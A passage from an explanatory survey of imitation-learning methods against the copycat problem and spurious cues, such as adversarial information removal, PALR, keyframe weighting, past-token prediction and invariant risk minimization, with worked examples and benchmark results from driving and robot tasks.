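| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1250 | 1336 |

The full method beat plain cloning on every robot and came close to the expert on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Humanoid it scored only 671 against the expert's 4963, so copying can't have been the only problem there. Permanently masking the past frame lowered the reward on HalfCheetah from 820 to −38.

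Dropout did worse than plain cloning with two frames on five of the six robots. Wen and colleagues point out that the previous action isn't a single input here, because it depends on many numbers in the past frame. They added a standard dropout layer, which usually blanks numbers one by one, whereas Bansal and colleagues erased the entire trail at once. The remaining numbers may still have revealed the previous action.

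Removing one component at a time gave mixed results. When the adversary didn't receive the current action, the reward fell from 1086 to 322 on Hopper but barely changed on Walker2d (1296 and 1310). The bottleneck without any adversary reached 2030 on Ant and 1260 on HalfCheetah, close or equal to the full method. This is surprising because the bottleneck doesn't use advance knowledge that the previous action is the problem. On Hopper, however, the bottleneck alone reached only 473 and the adversary alone 683, so the combination mattered.

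The method also made the policies worse at predicting the expert's actions. On Hopper, the adversary without the bottleneck raised the error on held-out demonstrations from 0.0009 to 0.0095, while the reward rose from 293 to 683. In a separate comparison, the full method raised this error from 0.0049 to 0.0087. As in the earlier Pong experiment, the policy with the lower held-out error earned less reward.

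To test whether the adversary had removed information about the previous action, Wen and colleagues trained a new network on Hopper to recover that action from the current action and the representation. The network's error was 0.0004 with the plain clone's representation and 0.0060 with the adversarially trained one, which was no better than the 0.0050 it achieved from the current action alone. However, the full method's actions on Hopper were easier to predict from past actions than the expert's (an error of 0.0023 against 0.0086), so some repetition may have remained.

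The comparison with methods that aren't offline is encouraging. On Walker2d, DAgger earned 701 with 100 expert queries and 2170 with 1,000, compared with 1296 for the full method. The search over causes by de Haan and colleagues reached 474, but Wen and colleagues limited it to 100 interactions with the environment, and a NeurIPS reviewer suspected that it would have beaten the full method with more.

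Reviewers also complained that the tasks were artificial, because they became partially observable only when the researchers deleted the velocities. Wen and colleagues wrote that the improvement with camera images was "not significant yet" and that causal confusion in image-based control remained an open question.

### A penalty in place of an adversary

Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, start from a condition that the finished policy should satisfy. Write $a^E_t$ for the expert's action and $a^I_t$ for the imitator's. The imitator leaks no harmful information about the past if, at every step,

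$$a^I_t \perp\!\!\!\perp a^E_{t-1} \mid a^E_t$$

The symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of". Among moments when the expert took the same action, the imitator's action must not depend on what the expert did just before. Consider the frames of the simplified drive in which the expert is braking. If a policy responds to the light, it brakes in most of these frames but not in those where the pedestrian has only just appeared, so it violates the condition. A policy that responds to the pedestrian satisfies the condition because it brakes in all of them.

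Their method, Past Action Leakage Regularization (PALR), imposes this independence on the representation. This is sufficient because the policy computes its action from the representation alone. A policy that ignored its input would also satisfy the condition, so the cloning loss is needed to keep the representation useful. When Seo and colleagues penalized the actions directly, performance was worse in six of eight settings.

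One way to measure a violation is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that the representation reveals about the previous action beyond what the current action reveals:

$$I(a_{t-1};\, e_t \mid a_t) = H(a_{t-1} \mid a_t) - H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

The demonstrations fix the first term, which is 0.29 bits in the simplified drive, so minimizing the expression means maximizing the second term. Wen and colleagues use an adversary to do this. The second term cannot be computed directly, so the adversary's prediction error serves as a proxy. MINE, another technique, trains a neural network to estimate mutual information. Both approaches need an extra network and underestimate the leak when that network performs poorly.

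PALR replaces the extra network with a formula based on a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two data points are. Suppose the representation leaks the previous action. Then, among moments with similar current actions, those with similar representations also tend to have similar previous actions. The Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) measures dependence of this kind. For a current action $a$, it is

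$$\mathrm{HSCIC}(e_t, a_{t-1} \mid a_t = a) = \big\| \mu_{e_t a_{t-1} \mid a} - \mu_{e_t \mid a} \otimes \mu_{a_{t-1} \mid a} \big\|^2$$

Each $\mu$ is an average that summarizes a distribution through the kernel. The first $\mu$ describes how representations and previous actions occur together, and the product after the minus sign describes how they would occur together if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, the average over all current actions is zero exactly when the independence holds. Continuous actions rarely repeat exactly, so the estimator uses a form of regression to pool samples with similar current actions. It needs only the pairwise similarities within a batch of training data. The policy minimizes the cloning loss plus $\alpha$ times this estimate, without an adversarial network.

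Seo and colleagues tested PALR on four MuJoCo robots, again with velocities removed, and on a lane-following task in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving policy received three camera images, each processed by a pretrained image network. Scores are on a 0 to 100 scale. The two numbers for the robots are for histories of two and four frames.

| Task | Plain cloning | Adversary | MINE | PALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
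| Hopper | 32.5 / 47.7 | 31.9 / 36.9 | 25.0 / 37.6 | 42.0 / 58.4 |
| Walker2d | 53.0 / 63.2 | 63.1 / 81.9 | 58.6 / 68.7 | 79.8 / 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 74.1 / 68.4 | 78.2 / 69.9 | 76.3 / 73.4 | 86.4 / 79.1 |
| Ant | 56.3 / 64.4 | 51.1 / 57.7 | 53.9 / 56.6 | 59.6 / 64.6 |
| CARLA lane following | 52.5 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 72.9 |

PALR had the highest average everywhere, although its lead over plain cloning on Ant is within the noise. The CARLA result is notable because the earlier method was weakest on images. On a second CARLA task, driving through a town, PALR scored −1.5 and no method achieved a meaningful result.

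In Seo and colleagues' experiments, the adversary did worse than plain cloning on Hopper and Ant, where Wen and colleagues had reported gains. The two papers used different demonstrations and different amounts of them (for Ant, Seo and colleagues used 30,000 recorded steps and Wen and colleagues used 1,000), which may explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues also found that the bottleneck alone improved results on Walker2d, but with two frames Seo and colleagues' version scored at most 44.3 there, below plain cloning's 53.0. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies a bottleneck to robot manipulation, but with a history of a single step, so it doesn't test copying.

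Seo and colleagues trained PALR policies offline with several values of $\alpha$, then kept the one that scored best in the simulator. They tuned the adversary and MINE the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a designer with only recordings couldn't select $\alpha$ this way. All the methods were sensitive to $\alpha$, and on Walker2d the value that minimized the measured leak did not give the highest score. Seo and colleagues leave choosing $\alpha$ from recordings alone to future work.

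*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) presents a benchmark for copying in driving planners. Its examples of existing remedies are still ChauffeurNet's dropout and PALR.

### When a failed adversary proves nothing

An adversary may fail to predict the previous action only because it is too weak. Suppose the encoder stores the brake light in two numbers. The first is a random 0 or 1, and the second is the same digit if the light is off and the opposite digit if it is on. Neither number reveals anything by itself, but comparing them reveals the light exactly. An adversary that can only add up weighted inputs will do no better than it would from the current action alone, so no information will appear to have leaked, even though a decoder with one more layer can read the light perfectly.

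The networks in these experiments are more capable than that, but the same logic applies. The adversary's error gives an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty about the previous action, but guaranteeing removal would require a lower bound. Training a new predictor afterwards, as Wen and colleagues did on Hopper, is a better check, though it also shows only what that predictor can find.

Seo and colleagues used HSCIC on held-out demonstrations to measure how much dependence on the previous action remained. Adversarial training left more than plain cloning did in five of eight robot settings. HSCIC favors PALR, which minimizes something very similar, but an estimate of conditional mutual information was also higher for adversarial training than for plain cloning in seven of the eight settings.

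PALR's results are puzzling, however. It lowered the measured dependence in all eight settings, but only by 0.1% to 2.9%. On Walker2d with two frames, the dependence fell by 1.5% while the score rose from 53.0 to 79.8. Perhaps most of the measured value is a floor that no policy could get below, in which case a small drop could be a large share of the real leak. Or the penalty may help for some other reason, such as discouraging overfitting.

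Seo and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.81 between measured dependence and score across plain clones trained on different amounts of data. But more data could independently reduce dependence and raise scores, so the correlation doesn't show that the leak caused the poor scores.

### Removing too much, or the wrong thing

Even perfect removal of the cue can make the policy worse when observations are imperfect. If the policy can predict the expert perfectly, the independence condition does no harm, because an imitator that always takes the expert's action satisfies it automatically. This holds even if the expert's choice depends on the previous action, as with the driver halfway through overtaking.

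In the earlier example, where the camera sometimes misreads the pedestrian, suppose hiding the light leaves a policy that agrees with the expert 90% of the time. A majority vote over the last three readings raises agreement to about 93%, because pedestrians rarely come or go between frames. This use of memory is legitimate and keeps working when the policy drives, since the policy's actions don't affect the readings. But the earlier readings also indicate whether a pedestrian was there a moment ago, and so whether the expert was braking. The vote therefore violates the condition, and a strong enough penalty for violating it would push the policy back to 90%. Other remedies try to keep such information while discouraging repetition.

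Removing a known cue also leaves any unidentified cues in place. An adversary trained to predict the previous action does not stop a policy from relying on a camera angle that happens to correlate with one task, although a designer with suitable labels could train an adversary to predict the recording environment instead. PlanTF showed that a second cue can easily replace the first, since hiding the car's past motion left its steering angle as a shortcut.

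*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid naming each cue by using general knowledge of physics. The method tests a trained driving planner by removing one detected object at a time from the planner's internal description of the scene and measuring how far the planned path moves. It also scores whether each object could physically affect the car, based on the object's type, its distance from the car's path and the time until a possible collision. If the plan depends heavily on an object scored as physically irrelevant, the method deletes that object while the planner is running. It uses physics because training data alone can't show that a cue is spurious when the cue accompanies the action in every recording.

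On an artificial benchmark where Guo and colleagues had decided which objects mattered, *CADET* identified the spurious ones with an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The next-best method that needs no retraining scored 0.50. The researchers also examined SparseDrive, an existing planner, on real recordings. On average, relevant objects influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one. Deleting the irrelevant objects changed the standard error measures by less than 0.1 meters. The researchers take this as evidence that those measures don't detect reliance on spurious cues, but it also means the measures can't be used to tell whether the plans improved.

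The physics score still relies on advance knowledge, and it can be wrong. An ambulance parked beside the road with its doors open would get a low score because it isn't moving and isn't in the car's path, but a careful driver slows down for it.

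## Using observation history without copying the last action

Removing the previous action from a representation can also remove useful memory, such as the earlier camera readings that helped detect a pedestrian. Keyframe weighting, residual action prediction and priming leave the history in the input and change how the network learns from it. All three assume that the policy's shortcut is to copy the previous action. Later work on robot arms reports policies whose actions depend too little on their recent actions, which looks like the opposite problem.

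### Extra weight on moments of change

Take the earlier example of a car at a red light, and suppose that the recording has 100 steps, with one switch from brake to throttle. Copying the driver's previous action is right on 99 of them. Now multiply the loss on the switch by $w$ and leave the other steps at weight 1. The weighted accuracy of copying is

$$\frac{99}{99+w}$$

With two possible actions, random guessing scores 50% for any $w$. Copying the last action does no better than this once $w$ reaches 99, because the switch then counts as much as all the other steps together.

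Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, find such moments automatically. They first train a small network $\psi$ to predict each action from the expert's earlier actions alone. Where it fails, the expert was probably responding to something in the scene. The policy then minimizes

$$\sum_t f(\mathrm{APE}_t)\,\big(\pi_\theta(\tilde o_t)-a_t\big)^2, \qquad \mathrm{APE}_t=\big(\psi(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t\big)^2$$

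where $\tilde o_t$ is the recent observation history, APE is the "action prediction error" and $f$ turns larger errors into larger weights. For driving, $f$ gave a weight of 5 to the tenth of frames with the largest errors and 1 to the rest.

In the red-light recording, ten frames, including the switch, would get the weight of 5, and copying would still score 96.4%. The weights can still be enough, because copying only has to score lower than the alternative. Wen and colleagues argue that cloning favors copying when actions change less often than the highest-reward policy makes errors. Suppose a policy that looks at the traffic light errs on 3% of frames of every kind. It scores 97% with or without the weights, which is lower than copying's unweighted score but higher than its weighted score.

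These weights also help in the earlier example of the misread pedestrian because, unlike the covariate-shift weights that failed there, they depend on what the expert did. When the camera reports a pedestrian and the brake light is off, the expert brakes in 32% of frames, and each of those frames is a change from not braking. A weight of 5 on changes raises braking's share to 70%, so the most accurate policy now brakes. A weight of 19 makes copying the last action no better than chance and raises the share to 90%, the same probability as when somebody switches the light off by hand. But above 171, the policy would stop braking even when the camera reports a pedestrian and the brake light is on. Wen and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their driving experiments, where a policy trained with very large weights sometimes failed to stay in its lane.

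The researchers tested the method on NoCrash-Dense, a set of 100 routes through heavy traffic in the CARLA simulator. When the policy received the car's speed as an input, it completed 42.7% of routes with one frame and 33.0% with seven. Keyframe weighting raised the seven-frame result to 43.4%, so it only made up for the loss from adding history. When they hid the speed, so that the policy needed earlier frames to infer it, the policy completed 9.2% of routes with one frame, 25.7% with seven, and 36.8% with seven frames and keyframe weighting.

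With the speed hidden, keyframe weighting also reduced the unweighted error on the training data, even though plain cloning minimizes that error directly. Plain cloning had evidently not reached the best fit to the data, so at least part of the problem was optimization rather than ambiguity in the recordings.

A designer using this method doesn't need to know which pixels reveal the previous action. However, the method assumes that abrupt changes mark real responses, and Wen and colleagues warn that it could also put large weights on wrongly recorded actions. They chose the weights by the reward earned in the simulator, so that step wasn't offline.

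### Predicting the change in action

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, divide the network into two branches. The history branch $M_\phi$ receives all recent frames and learns to predict the change in action, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$. The policy branch receives the current frame $o_t$, along with features $m_t$ from inside the history branch, and predicts the action itself:

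$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(a_t-a_{t-1}\mid \tilde o_t;\phi)\big], \qquad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(a_t\mid o_t,m_t;\theta)\big]$$

A stop-gradient between the branches keeps the second objective from changing the history branch. Without it, the policy's loss could train the history branch to pass along the previous action.

Predicting the change is useful because "no change" doesn't reveal which action to repeat. In the simplified drive, where the expert's action changes 5% of the time, knowing only the change gives 0.05 bits about the previous action, out of a possible 1 bit. Chuang and colleagues also prove that

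$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1}) \ \ge\ H(r_t\mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t\mid m_t)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so better predictions of the change guarantee that $m_t$ carries more information about the current action beyond what the previous action provides. The researchers acknowledge that this does not guarantee that $m_t$ excludes the previous action. The features come from inside the network and may contain more information than its final prediction.

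On NoCrash-Dense with the speed hidden, the method completed 52.0% of routes, compared with 34.1% for plain cloning from the same history. Without the stop-gradient, it completed 45.0%. Even when the history branch learned to predict the previous action, which it was supposed to leave out, the policy completed 47.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from separating the branches.

Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy kept it moving, then replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, which made the car appear stationary. The plain clone switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, the keyframe-weighted policy in 23.0% and the two-branch policy in 16.2%. This is better evidence of copying than predictable actions are, because the researchers changed only the history, so any change in the decision came from it.

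### Starting from a guess based on the current frame

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, give the network an easier shortcut than copying. A *priming module* $g_\phi$ sees only the current frame and makes a rough prediction $\zeta_t$ of the action. The main network $f_\theta$ receives this prediction along with the whole history. Both train on the expert's action:

$$\zeta_t = g_\phi(o_t), \qquad \min_\phi \sum_t \ell(\zeta_t,a_t), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_t \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde o_t,\zeta_t),a_t\big)$$

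The main network could still learn to copy the last action. Wen and colleagues argue that it tends not to, because networks learn simple functions of their inputs first and $\zeta_t$ is already close to the answer. They illustrate this with a regression problem whose training data come from $1.5x^5+2x$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, where $1.5x^4+2x$ is nearly the same. Given $x^5$ as an extra input, a network also fits the true function between 1 and 2, with an error of 0.24. If the extra input is $x^4$, the network learns $1.5x^4+2x$ and its error between 1 and 2 is 9.06, so the extra input can also steer a network toward the wrong answer.

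Both 2022 papers use the same driving benchmark with the speed hidden and report identical results for the older methods. The 2021 results come from separate experiments, so the columns below are not directly comparable.

| Routes completed (%) | 2021 experiments | 2022 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Seven frames, plain cloning | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Dropout on past frames | 25.3 | 35.6 |
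| Adversary against the previous action | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| DAgger, with at least 120,000 expert queries | 28.3 | 42.7 |
| Keyframe weighting | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Priming | – | 49.3 |
| Residual action prediction | – | 52.0 |

The difference between the last two methods is within the spread across training runs. Priming also reduced the number of routes on which the car ran out of time from 36.1 to 12.0. These timeouts often occurred because the car had stopped and never restarted. When the priming module received the whole history instead of the current frame, success fell to 37.1%, so the benefit depends on the module's input.

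Priming and residual action prediction both assume that the current frame contains no spurious cue. This assumption fails in the original brake light example, where the lamp is visible in that frame. The priming module would learn to predict the action from the lamp, and the policy branch of the two-branch network could do the same. Keyframe weighting doesn't have this weakness, since it emphasizes the moments when the lamp doesn't match the driver's action.

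### Predicting past actions on purpose

Many recent robot policies are *diffusion policies*, which start with random noise and repeatedly refine it into a sequence of actions. If the demonstrations show two ways around an obstacle, a diffusion policy can follow one of them, while a policy trained by regression tends to average the two. Diffusion policies usually predict a *chunk* of future actions at once.

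In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) reused the earlier test of how predictable a policy's actions are. They divided the predictor's error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's actions. A ratio above 1 means the policy is more predictable than the expert, which suggests copying. On three simulated manipulation tasks, regression policies had ratios above 1, while diffusion policies had ratios of about 0.01 to 0.1. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions.

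Their remedy, past-token prediction, is nearly the reverse of the adversarial method, because it trains the policy to output past actions as well as future ones:

$$\hat a_{t-k:t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t})$$

The method first trains an image encoder on short histories. It then freezes the encoder, stores its output for every frame, and trains the rest of the policy on long histories of these stored outputs. At deployment, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. This selection raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

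Averaging their reported success rates over six simulated tasks gives:

| Policy | Two frames | Long history | Long history, predicting past actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 50% | 17% | 81% |
| Regression | 31% | 65% | 68% |

On four real-robot tasks that require memory, the full method averaged 70%, compared with 15% for the two-frame policy.

The policies in the regression row fit the older diagnosis poorly. They were more predictable than the expert, yet a longer history doubled their average success, so predictability alone doesn't show that copying does much harm. A low ratio also doesn't prove that a diffusion policy ignores the past. Starting each chunk from fresh noise makes actions less predictable, and so do the jerky corrections of a policy that is failing for some other reason.

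### Too much of the past, or too little?

The two diagnoses are compatible, because a policy can make poor use of its own past actions and still rely on a spurious cue elsewhere in the history. The robots that made dropping motions with an empty gripper were running diffusion policies. Experiments from 2026 also suggest that the type of policy is only part of the explanation.

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with different architectures, history lengths and amounts of data. The transformer design that Torne and colleagues used often failed with long histories. A convolutional design that could look up past frames individually performed much better with them. When the task was to fit a square part onto a peg, a longer history still reduced this design's performance with 50 demonstrations,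 but with 200 the drop was not statistically significant. When the task was to pick up a block, performance did not drop with any amount of data.

All these policies already predicted past actions, as the original diffusion policy did, so predicting them doesn't guarantee success. When Agarwal and colleagues removed this objective, long-history policies did worse on two tasks with the usual amount of data, but removing it made little difference with half as much. They call the benefit of past-action prediction alone "unclear" and find that it works better with a frozen encoder. Freezing alone can't explain the gap that Torne and colleagues reported, because their comparison policies also had frozen encoders. However, Mark and colleagues found that freezing lowered success from 55.5% to 43.5% on a task where a simulated robot enters a seven-digit password.

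Their results also suggest that chunking helps. Policies trained to predict 50 actions at a time kept better track of how many buttons they had pressed than policies trained to predict 10. This held even when the robot executed only 10 actions before predicting again, so the benefit came from training. This is probably because the previous action is much more useful for predicting the next action than for predicting one 50 steps later. The driving policies in the earlier experiments predicted one action at a time, which made copying much more effective.

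*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a different account. A policy that predicts a single action from an older observation matched or beat chunking. Delayed policies also fit human demonstrations better, as expected if people react with a lag. If they do, the history contains a real cause of the action, and removing everything related to the past would remove that cause too.

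Mark and colleagues more strictly tested the claim that policies retain too little information. They added a loss that trained the password policy to predict the number of buttons pressed so far, which was exactly what it needed to remember. Accuracy on held-out demonstrations improved, but in the policy's own rollouts it fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The policy had learned to infer the count from features that predicted it only in expert histories.

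In tests on real robots, past-token prediction raised average success from 12.8% to 31.8%. It helped most where past movements showed how far the task had progressed, as in taking apart and restacking a puzzle. Success remained at zero when the robot had to search for a key. In that task, the robot pulls away from a drawer both after finding it empty and after failing to grip it, so the movement doesn't show which happened.

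Agarwal and colleagues suspect that policies with long histories fail because they overfit and then encounter covariate shift. For one architecture on the peg task, longer histories lowered training and validation error but also lowered success. They propose *variable-history training*, which starts with short histories and gradually mixes in longer ones. With little data, long-history policies trained this way matched the best short-history ones on three tasks, and the method doesn't require identifying a spurious cue. But each result comes from one training run and reports the checkpoint that did best in the simulator.

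Vision-language-action models may instead make too little use of their history. *Present but Not Remembered* (2026) examined three of them without retraining and found that their stored history contained almost no information that wasn't also in the current frame. The history affected the action only when the current frame was nearly lost. Such a model has little opportunity to copy from its history, but it also can't do tasks that depend on memory.

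Other designs provide that memory more directly. *AR-VLA* (2026) stores the robot's past actions and uses them to generate the next ones. It clearly outperformed existing policies on two memory tasks, one of which required remembering where the robot had hidden a battery under a cup. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) instead learns when to use the history, because longer histories often reduce performance on tasks that don't need them.

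## Learning what stays the same across labelled environments

Most of the remedies so far need someone to name the spurious cue, usually the previous action. A designer who can't name it may still know the source of each recording, such as the car, camera or hospital it came from. The designer can then look for features that predict the expert's action equally well for every source.

### A policy that is optimal in every environment

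In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an objective for training neural networks. They object to the usual practice of pooling and shuffling data from different sources, because shuffling destroys the information about which links are stable.

Their objective (IRM for short) splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the observation into features, and a final step $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Write $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$. In behavior cloning, this would be the cloning loss on the recordings from one group. The objective is

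$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires the same final step to be optimal in each environment separately. With the usual losses, this means a feature value that occurs in two environments must have the same average action in both.

Solving this exactly would mean running a separate optimization for each environment inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty:

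$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole policy and outputs the log-odds of each action, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient of the loss in environment $e$ with respect to $w$ shows whether scaling all the log-odds up or down would lower that loss. If it would, the policy is underconfident or overconfident in that environment, and the penalty is positive.

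### Two fleets with different brake lights

Suppose a company records an expert driving two fleets of cars, and the expert brakes half the time. In both fleets, the camera's reading of the pedestrian matches the expert's action 75% of the time. The dashboard brake light matches it 90% of the time in fleet A and 80% in fleet B, where more of the lamps are faulty. The two cues err independently. The trained policy will later drive cars with badly wired lamps, which match the right action only 10% of the time. The percentages come from an image experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues.

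| Cue | Fleet A | Fleet B | Both fleets pooled | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's reading: accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Camera's reading: best log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Lamp: accuracy | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Lamp: best log-odds | 2.20 | 1.39 | 1.73 | −2.20 |

A policy cloned from the pooled data follows the lamp whenever the two cues disagree, because the lamp's log-odds of being right (1.73) are higher than the other cue's (1.10). The policy is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time at deployment.

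The constraint rules this policy out. A policy based on the lamp should output log-odds of 2.20 in fleet A but 1.39 in fleet B, so no single final step is optimal in both. A policy that uses both cues has the same problem. When the lamp is on but the camera reports no pedestrian, the best log-odds are 1.10 in fleet A and 0.29 in fleet B. A policy that uses only the reading satisfies the constraint. A policy that ignores every input also satisfies it but predicts less well, so the objective selects the one that uses the reading.

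The penalty is weaker than the constraint. A lamp policy that outputs 1.73 has a gradient of about −0.087 in fleet A, where more confidence would reduce the loss, and +0.087 in fleet B, where less confidence would. The squares of these gradients sum to only 0.015, while the lamp policy's total loss is 0.28 lower than the reading policy's. The weight $\lambda$ must therefore exceed about 19 for the reading policy to have a lower penalized loss than the lamp policy, and about 62 for it to have a lower one than the best pooled policy that uses both cues.

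Now suppose the lamp matches the action 85% of the time in both fleets. Its best log-odds are 1.73 in each, so the penalty is zero and minimizing the objective produces a policy that follows the lamp. Adding more fleets with the same rate would not change this result, even if the lamp failed completely at deployment.

Choosing the groups therefore takes advance knowledge, and the choice matters. Splitting the data into random halves doesn't help, because every link is equally strong in both. But the lamp can work properly in every group. In the simplified drive from earlier, the lamp differs from the action only when a pedestrian has just appeared or left. If this happens in 5% of frames on quiet roads and 20% on busy ones, the lamp matches the action 95% of the time on quiet roads and 80% on busy ones, while the camera's accuracy stays the same. Labelling the roads as quiet or busy would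 then be enough to show that the lamp is a spurious cue.

The original image experiment, Colored MNIST, required telling handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong and colored the digits so that color predicted the label better than shape did, using the same rates as in the table. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, where the link between color and label was reversed. Training with the penalty reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only gray images reached 73.0% on the test environment, and the highest expected accuracy for any policy based on shape was 75%.

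This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the penalized network's settings partly by its accuracy on the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. Someone with only recordings can't do that, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

### Invariant Causal Imitation Learning

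IRM treats each example as separate, but actions in a demonstration affect later observations. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, designed a method for offline imitation that takes this into account. They assume that each observation combines a state $s_t$, which contains everything the expert responds to, with "noise" $\eta^e_t$, which contains the spurious cues and can behave differently in each environment. One encoder $\phi$, shared by all environments, extracts the state, and each environment has its own encoder $\mu^e$ for the noise:

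$$s_t = \phi(x^e_t), \qquad \eta^e_t = \mu^e(x^e_t)$$

The networks train on a sum of five losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\pi} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{mi}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}}$$

The policy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\pi} = -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is ordinary behavior cloning, except that the policy receives only the state.

The invariance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -H(c(s_t))$ uses an adversary, much like the one that removed the previous action in the earlier method. A classifier $c$ learns to predict from the state which environment a recording came from. The state encoder learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible by maximizing their entropy $H$.

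An encoder that always output the same number would defeat the classifier, so the dynamics loss requires the two encodings together to keep enough information to predict what happens next. A shared network $g_s$ predicts the next state from the current state and action. A separate network $g^e_\eta$ for each environment does the same for the noise, and a decoder $\psi$ combines the predictions into the next observation:

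$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \big\| x^e_{t+1} - \psi\big(g_s(s_t,a_t),\ g^e_\eta(\eta^e_t,a_t)\big)\big\|^2$$

The information the policy doesn't need should end up in the noise encoding, but the state could still contain a copy of it. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mi}}$ discourages this by penalizing the mutual information between $s_t$ and $\eta^e_t$. The neural estimator MINE approximates this mutual information.

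The energy loss addresses covariate shift rather than spurious cues. Before the main training, another network learns to assign low energy to observations like the expert's and high energy to others. During the main training, the policy chooses an action, the learned dynamics model predicts the next observation, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}}$ is the energy of that prediction. This discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar situations. The method is still offline because the predicted observation comes from a model learned from the recordings.

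The designer has to supply recordings from at least two environments, each labelled with its environment. Bica and colleagues also assume that nothing hidden influences the expert, that the state has the same distribution and the same link to the action in every environment, and that the environments differ only in features that do not cause the action.

### When the classifier removes a cause

That last assumption is hard to satisfy. Suppose doctors at two hospitals follow the same rule for mechanical ventilation. Among patients who are otherwise alike, they ventilate 60% of those over 70 and 20% of the younger ones. In hospital A, 30% of patients are over 70, while in hospital B, 60% are.

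Age is a cause, and it predicts the action in the same way at both hospitals, so a policy could use it and still satisfy the IRM constraint. But age also helps predict the hospital. With equal numbers of recordings from each, a classifier that predicts B for older patients and A for younger ones is right 65% of the time. Discarding age can therefore lower the invariance loss, and the encoder will discard it if that loss has a strong enough weight. The policy then gives older and younger patients the same chance of ventilation, about 38%.

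Discarding age also makes the link between the representation and the doctors' decisions unstable. Among these otherwise similar patients, the doctors ventilate 32% in hospital A and 44% in hospital B, and nothing left in the representation explains the difference. The classifier can't tell the hospitals apart, but the policy no longer meets the original definition of invariance. For this reason, Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned against matching the distribution of features across environments.

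The opposite error, keeping only the lamp, is also possible. In the two fleets above, the lamp is on half the time in both, so a classifier given only the lamp can't distinguish the fleets. Even given both the lamp and the camera's reading, it can identify the fleet correctly only 52.5% of the time. A state encoding that contains just the lamp therefore gets a perfect invariance loss, and it also gives a better cloning loss than the reading does. The shared dynamics model somewhat discourages this encoding, because the lamp follows the action less reliably in fleet B, but the classifier doesn't discourage it at all.

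One could also give the classifier the expert's action, as Wen and colleagues did with their adversary. Among frames in which the driver brakes, the lamp is on 90% of the time in fleet A and 80% in fleet B, so the classifier could now detect it. This would not stop the method from discarding age, though, since the ventilated patients in hospital B would still be older on average. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this kind of matching could solve Colored MNIST but would fail if some digits were more common in one environment than another.

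### Control tasks and ventilator decisions

Bica and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks with 1 to 20 demonstrations from each of two training environments. In three tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft), they added scaled copies of some real state variables. The scale was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and a random number between −1 and 1 at test. In the fourth task, the Atari game BeamRider, they rotated the screen 10 degrees left or right for training and kept it upright at test.

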